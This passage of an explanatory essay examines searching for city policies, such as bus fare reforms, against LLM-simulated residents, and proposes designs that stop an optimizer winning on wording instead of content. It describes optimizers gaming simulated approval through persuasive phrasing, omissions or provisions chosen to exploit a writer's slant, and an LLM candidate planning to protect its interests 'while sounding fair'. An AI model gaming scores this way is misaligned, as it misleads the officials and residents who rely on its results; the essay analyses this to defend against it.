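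The comparison with human mediators doesn't show how much the selection step contributed, because the machine may also just write better. An earlier DeepMind study, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker et al., 2022), tested this more directly by comparing the full system with a version that lacked the final ranking step. People preferred statements from the full system, so selecting by predicted approval did raise real approval. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the process, those members were more likely to disagree with the result. Readers were evidently responding to the content of the statements as well as to how smoothly they were written.

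Critics have focused on what agreement leaves out. Melanie Garson, a specialist in conflict resolution at University College London, told the *Guardian* that some minorities might be too small to influence a group statement yet bear most of its consequences. She also pointed out that participants miss the chance to explain their feelings to each other, and that doing so can build empathy. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't check facts, so a statement can win approval while repeating a group's mistake. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) see a use for such tools in exploring where people might agree, but warn against using them to make binding decisions or to justify decisions after the fact.

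DeepMind has since released code that runs the procedure by prompting general-purpose models instead of using the specially trained ones. This makes the method easier to use, but the original results don't show whether a prompted model predicts people's rankings as well as the model trained on their ratings.

### What a successful transfer shows

If a stable simulated gain does not appear among real residents, the simulator is wrong, but the city needs a large survey to establish this. In the example with a sixfold exaggeration, the tuned wording really raised approval from 48 to 51 percent. With 1,000 residents reading each text, a standard test would detect that difference only about a quarter of the time. To detect it four times out of five, the city would need about 4,400 residents per text. With a smaller survey, the city could easily mistake partial transfer for none.

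If the gain does appear among residents, it shows that they like the text, not that the reform is better, since even a perfect simulator would score persuasive wording higher. The same applies to the Habermas Machine, whose participants judged statements rather than the results of any policy. A statement about the voting age may be widely liked because it describes a good compromise or because it leaves out the part that people would argue about.

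Real approval also doesn't predict well what people will do. In the human data that Li and Ji used, support for climate policies correlated at only 0.12 with effort on the tree-planting task, and interventions that raised support more didn't tend to raise effort more. Even if the half-fare text wins over real residents, the city would still have to find out how many would fill in the form and take the bus.

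## Designs that keep the search on policy content

The simplest way to stop an optimizer from improving the description is to let it change only the policy.

### Searching over numbers

The search could represent the half-fare reform as three fields: discount (50 percent), income limit ($25,000) and enrolment method (by form). The optimizer changes the values, and a program inserts them into a fixed paragraph for the respondents to read. Since the name is not a field, the optimizer cannot replace it with a more appealing one.

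Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, searched for income tax rates in this way. A language model called the planner sets the rates for 100 simulated workers. Once per simulated tax year it outputs a list of changes to seven tax brackets, none larger than 20 points. Llama 3.1 8B plays the workers, whose incomes and personas follow US census data, and they respond by choosing how many hours to work. Each worker's wellbeing is

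$$u = \frac{z^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - \psi\, l^{\delta} - (1-s)\,\varphi$$

where *z* is income after tax, *l* is hours worked, and *s* is 1 if the model playing the worker declares itself satisfied with its taxes and 0 if not. The parameter η sets how quickly extra income loses its value, ψ and δ set the burden of work, and φ is the penalty for dissatisfaction. The planner tries to maximise total wellbeing, with more weight on low earners.

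Its final schedule raised this total 93 percent above the level under actual US rates. The researchers then tried small changes to that schedule and found one that raised it 114 percent. Both figures come from the same simulation the planner used for its search, and no real taxpayers judged the result, but the gain can't have come from how the policy was worded.

It could still have come from quirks in how the model reads numbers. In one printed example, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 is satisfied because he keeps 68 cents of his next dollar and his target is 65. A planner could learn to stop just short of such thresholds, much as a shop charges $49.99. Larger errors about content are also possible. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) points out that an earlier system, the AI Economist, arrived at tax rates above 50 percent for every income and up to 80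 percent for low earners, which few governments would consider.

When Karten and colleagues let the workers elect their planner, candidates published written platforms, and that single free-text field was enough for wording to affect the search again. In one example, a candidate's reasoning describes a plan that protects its own interests "while sounding fair to the median voter".

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that real people like what a content-only search finds. In the study's game, four players receive coins each round and decide how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 percent. A rule then divides the fund among them. One player often starts with more coins than the other three.

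The researchers trained neural networks to imitate people, using data from about 4,000 earlier participants. These simulated players read no text. They take in each player's coins, contribution and payout as numbers, and they vote for rule A over rule B with probability

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(R_A - R_B)}}$$

where *R* is the player's total payout under a rule, relative to the coins they started with. Reinforcement learning searched for the rule that won the most simulated votes. New groups of people then played ten rounds under that rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which one to play again for money.

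| Rival rule | Human votes for the searched rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Payout in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Payout according to the share of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule tuned on purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| People trained for about an hour to divide the fund | 62.4% |

The margin over the third rival disappeared when the starting coins were most unequal. The two searches in the fourth row differed only in how the simulated players behaved, which shows that the quality of the simulation matters even when nobody reads any text.

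A city would find this success hard to copy. The networks had learned from thousands of people playing the same game, and the voters had experienced both rules before choosing. Koster and colleagues say that people might have responded differently if the rules had been explained to them instead, and that the result could then depend on the wording of the explanation. A city could let residents try both fare schemes in a pilot, but most residents will judge the schemes by reading a short description.

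Fields also leave out a good deal of policy. A discount fits easily into a field, but it is harder to fit in rules about whether a driver may wave through a passenger whose card has failed, or how staff should treat an applicant without payslips. Residents may care more about these rules than about ten points of discount. The search is also limited to the options on its menu. If nobody lists automatic enrolment for people who receive housing support, the optimizer will never propose it, whereas a model drafting freely might.

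Even the fixed paragraph can favour some values over others. If it gives the cost per day and the savings per year, expensive reforms will have an advantage throughout the search. In the simulated transport votes by Yan and colleagues, the leading packages stayed largely the same under three voting methods, and Houston's simulated residents favoured a different package from Chicago's. But Yan and colleagues left framing effects for future work, so the winners could still depend on how the prompt described the packages. Repeating the search with two or three templates would show whether they do.

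### A writer with no stake in the score

For policies that need prose, the city could separate choosing the terms from describing them. The optimizer produces a list of terms, and a separate writer, either a person or a model, turns it into a description with fixed headings: who gains, how much, under what conditions, who pays, and what remains undecided. The writer sees no approval figures and is not rewarded based on them. The writer also never sees the optimizer's own text, because its phrases would otherwise end up in the description.

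No published study seems to have tested this arrangement in a policy search. Conjoint experiments use a rigid version of the template. In the hotel experiment, one extra clause accounted for more than half of the club's value, which suggests that the template should help, because giving every feature one line leaves no room for such a clause.

The optimizer can still exploit the writer's slant, though. If *W(c)* is the text the writer produces for reform *c*, the optimizer now searches for the reform with the highest *A(c, W(c))*. It can't edit the text, but it can learn which provisions lead to a favourable description. Suppose the writer is a language model that describes anything involving nurses warmly. The optimizer could add free travel for nurses on their birthdays, at almost no cost, and every description of the reform would then emphasize how grateful nurses are. This does change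 the policy's content, but respondents would favour the reform far more than the added benefit justifies.

That kind of learning takes many rounds of feedback. The city can prevent most of it by searching over fields and bringing in the writer only for the finalists. What remains is an ordinary slant that happens to suit one finalist better than another. In the earlier example with a content spread of 0.5 log-odds and a wording spread of 1.06, content explained 18 percent of the winner's lead. If a template cut the wording spread to 0.2 (an invented figure), content's share would rise to

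$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 86\%$$

A second writer working from the same terms would show how large the slant is, but disinterested writers are hard to find. In California the attorney general, an elected politician, writes the official titles and summaries of ballot measures, and campaigns have gone to court over the wording. The template also creates a fairness problem, because the half-fare reform has an income limit and an application form to explain, while the monthly cap needs only one sentence. Giving the half-fare reform more space draws attention to its conditions, but an equal length limit may leave no room for them.

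### Many wordings, some of them hidden

The city could score each reform under many descriptions instead of looking for one fair one. Suppose again that residents prefer the cap by 0.5 log-odds and that approval of each reform varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 1.06. With 20 wordings of each reform, comparing the best scores picks the cap 74 percent of the time. Comparing the averages picks it 93 percent of the time, because the average of 20 random wordings has a standard deviation of only 1.06/√20, or 0.24. If the standard deviation for the cap is 0.39 instead, comparing the best scores picks the cap about 9 percent of the time, and comparing the averages picks it about 98 percent of the time.

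The worst score can show that approval is fragile, but it is a poor basis for ranking. Its bias is the opposite of the best score's, because it lowers the rank of whichever reform's scores vary more with wording. Suppose residents really prefer the half-fare reform by 0.5. On a scale where the cap's typical wording scores 0, the worst of the half-fare reform's 20 wordings would average −1.48 and the cap's worst would average −0.73, so the less popular reform would rank first. The city should therefore rank by the average and report the worst score next to it.

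All of this assumes that the wordings differ from each other in every relevant way. Paraphrases of a tuned text don't. A model that must preserve the meaning will keep the grateful passenger in the first sentence and the cost in the last, and it won't restore an application form that the original left out. Each wording's effect then has a part *b* that all *M* paraphrases of a draft share and a part that varies between them, with variances σ<sub>b</sub>² and σ<sub>e</sub>²:

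$$\text{variance of the average wording effect} = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{M}$$

Adding paraphrases shrinks only the second term. If the two parts are equally large in the bus example, the search picks the cap 63 percent of the time with a single wording of each reform and 68 percent with 20 paraphrases, and a thousand paraphrases do no better. To get real variety, the writers have to start from the list of policy terms rather than the winning paragraph.

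The city can also check the search with hidden wordings, which are descriptions that the optimizer never scores and that the city uses once, on the finalists. A draft that gets 66 percent in the visible wordings and 48 percent in the hidden ones has gained from its phrasing. If the city reworks its drafts after each disappointing hidden score, the hidden set becomes less useful, because the city has started to search on those wordings too. If the same model wrote both sets from the same paragraph, they will share omissions.

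The closest test of wording stability under optimization comes from reward models. *reWordBench* (2025) describes a reward model trained with a penalty for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently. Its scores also became more stable under kinds of rewriting that weren't in its training. When the researchers optimized outputs against it, the results consistently beat those from an ordinary reward model, as judged by a language model that may have its own stylistic biases. Training simulated respondents this way would also suppress the reactions that real people have to wording.

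Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that watch a recorded attempt at a task and judge it against a written instruction. General-purpose models often changed their verdict when only the phrasing of the instruction changed, and specialised models did this much less often. But some models gave consistent verdicts that were systematically wrong. A simulator could likewise look reliable because its answers stay the same across wordings, even if it ignores the application form in all of them.

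Testing more wordings doesn't have to require more answers. A hundred personas who each read ten descriptions give as many answers as a thousand who each read the same one, but the second arrangement is far less informative because all its answers share the shift caused by a single wording. In their sneakers-and-boots experiment, Helm and Priebe found that using 20 paraphrases with five answers each detected more real differences than using five paraphrases with 20 answers each, for nearly every model. Their permutation test then checks whether an observed difference could be due to chance.

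### Showing the opposing description

In a real campaign, residents would also hear from opponents of the half-fare reform. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman argued in 2007 that framing research had neglected this kind of competition. They thought earlier experiments exaggerated the importance of framing because participants had mostly read one side's frame or none, according to *chong and druckman framing public opinion in competitive democracies*, adambrown.info's notes on their article.

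Druckman showed in 2004 that equivalence framing effects, including the one in the disease problem, could largely disappear when participants also saw the opposite frame or discussed the problem with people who had seen it. Chong and Druckman then tested competing emphasis frames. When participants read two opposing strong frames, their opinions ended up close to those of people who had read neither. When one frame was strong and the other weak, opinions moved in the direction of the strong one, even if participants saw the weak one more often.

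The text opposing each reform needs as much care as the text supporting it. If the optimizer has refined the supporting text over twenty rounds, a hastily written reply will be too weak to balance it. A fairer design would run a second search for the most damaging accurate description of each reform and show respondents both texts in random order. The approval figure would then be closer to the support the reform could keep during a campaign.

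Simulated respondents may not weigh two sides as people do. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used simulated voters to repeat part of America in One Room, a 2019 event. At that event, 526 registered voters answered a survey, studied balanced briefings on five policy areas, discussed them, and answered again. The simulated voters had the same 13 demographic traits as the real ones and also read balanced briefings. The table gives the average change, on a 0-to-10 scale, on five questions about supporters of the opposing party. Negative numbers mean less hostility.

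| Respondents | Change after the briefing |
|---|---|
| Real people | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

None of the five matched the human change. The treatments weren't identical, since the event also included group discussions and expert sessions, but the extra hours would more plausibly increase the human change than shrink it to a fifth. Views of the other party are also very different from approval of a bus fare. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, where it moved in the opposite direction from people on 12 of 47.

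When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess, GPT-5.1 and Gemini both still moved by −0.75. Much of the change evidently had nothing to do with the arguments, so opposing texts may not cancel out. A city could run the same check by putting an irrelevant article before the survey question. If that changes approval of the half-fare reform, a change after two opposing descriptions doesn't show that the personas have weighed them.

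Attempts to correct the simulated reactions had mixed results. Letting simulated voters see each other's answers reduced GPT-5.1's reversals from four of the five questions to one, but it increased Gemini's overreaction from 6.5 to 18 times the human change. Placing the persona before the briefing in the prompt removed Gemini's reversals, but its average change was still more than five times too large.

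### Other models, then real people

A second model family is more useful for testing finalists than for averaging, with a finalist kept only if it also leads when tested on a model that the search never used. Although GPT-5.1 and Gemini erred in opposite directions, averaging helps only if the models' errors are unrelated, and many models exaggerate. The five models in the table above average −0.66, about three times the human change.

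*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two checks that can rule out some models with little or no human data. In the first, a model is asked for the opinions of men, of women and of the average person, and the average has to fall between the other two. The second tests whether the model shows differences between groups where they should exist and none where they shouldn't. None of the nine models tested passed both checks. One version of GPT-3.5 showed a large gap between men and women in how harmful they found false claims about abortion, as expected, but it also showed a gap on statements such as "A circle is round." GPT-4 showed no gap on either.

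The city's version could check that approval among all adults falls between approval among bus passengers and approval among everyone else. It could also include a reform that nobody should like, such as free travel for the mayor's relatives. Passing these checks doesn't show that a simulator is accurate, but finding a failure costs only a few dollars.

The finalists eventually need a crossing test on residents, in which each person reads one of the four texts. If the simulator exaggerates wording effects sixfold, the cap's real lead, averaged over both wordings, is about 6 points (55.5 to 49.5 percent). A survey of roughly 2,200 residents, 540 per text, would detect that lead four times out of five. Detecting the half-fare reform's 3-point gain from wording would take about 4,400 residents per text, so finding out which reform is more popular takes far fewer respondents than measuring how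 much the wording helped.

This works only if the better reform is still among the finalists. A search that rewrites only its highest-scoring drafts may end with eight versions of the half-fare reform, and residents can't choose a cap that the optimizer dropped in the second round. At least one draft of each distinct reform should go to the human survey, whatever its simulated score.

Simulated answers can still be useful at that stage. Hullman and colleagues describe statistical calibration, which combines a small human sample with a large simulated one. In its simplest form the estimate is

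$$\hat{H} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - s_j)$$

where *s* is a simulated answer, *h* is a real one, and the second sum covers people whose answers the city has both asked for and simulated. The second term removes the simulator's average error. The method is more precise than the human sample alone only if *h* − *s* varies less than *h* does. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided, the simulated answer has to match the person's own more than 75 percent of the time, while in the Singapore study it matched around 40 percent of the time, though on questions that often had more than two options. Refined versions limit the damage by giving poor predictions less weight. The correction also covers only texts that people have actually read, so it can't steer a search through new ones.

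To steer a search, the city would have to collect human answers while the search is running. Tacchetti and colleagues call this difficulty a paradox, because finding a good rule takes an accurate model of people, but the model has no data on how people react to a good rule. In a later version of the coin-game research, researchers started from a random rule, collected votes, retrained the simulated players, searched again and tried the new rule with new people. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules that people had designed. Each cycle gives the simulator data on the rules the search has just reached, which a single check at the end can't do.

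### The bus reforms under each design

In the invented example, the optimizer chose the half-fare reform because of its tuned wording. The table shows what each design would have done with the same two reforms. The row for a second model family uses an effect 4.4 times the human one, which Bang and colleagues measured for plain Gemma personas, instead of about six times.

| Design | Half-fare v cap | Choice | Added cost |
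|---|---|---|---|
| Fields in a plain template | 48 v 55 | Cap | None per survey |
| Separate writer for the finalists | 48 v 55, plus any slant | Cap, unless the slant favours half fares by over 7 points | One text and one survey per finalist |
| Average over paraphrases of the tuned texts | About 66 v 60 | Half-fare | None, with fewer personas per text |
| Average of neutral and tuned wordings | 57 v 57.5 | Too close to call | One more survey per finalist |
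| Worst of neutral and tuned wordings | 48 v 55 | Cap | One more survey per finalist |
| Opposing description | Unknown | Unknown | A second search for opposing texts |
| Second model family, tuned texts | 61 v 59 | Half-fare | One more survey per finalist |
| Real people, crossed wordings | 49.5 v 55.5 | Cap | About 2,200 interviews |

The two designs that still pick the half-fare reform, paraphrasing the text and testing it on a second company's model, might also reassure a city most. Both leave the grateful passenger in the text and the cost hard to notice, so the tuned text keeps its lead through every paraphrase and the second model gives the same result as the first.

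All the simulated checks on eight finalists would cost less than the search. If each human interview cost $3, the final survey would cost about $6,500, which is four to eight times the cost of the search but less than 0.1% of the $10 million the city is about to spend each year.

Only some of these designs have been tested with an optimizer. Searches over numbers have been run in full, for taxes in simulation and for the coin game with human votes, and repeated human rounds also worked in the coin game. Training for stable scores held up when researchers optimized outputs against a reward model. Penalties on misleading persuasion also held up in the courtroom experiment, but they don't prevent the selective use of true statements. Experiments on people give good support for competing frames, but the researchers wrote both sides. Separate template writers, hidden wordings and vetoes by a second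 model family are still only proposals for policy search, and an optimizer might find ways around them that don't appear in an example with two reforms and four texts.
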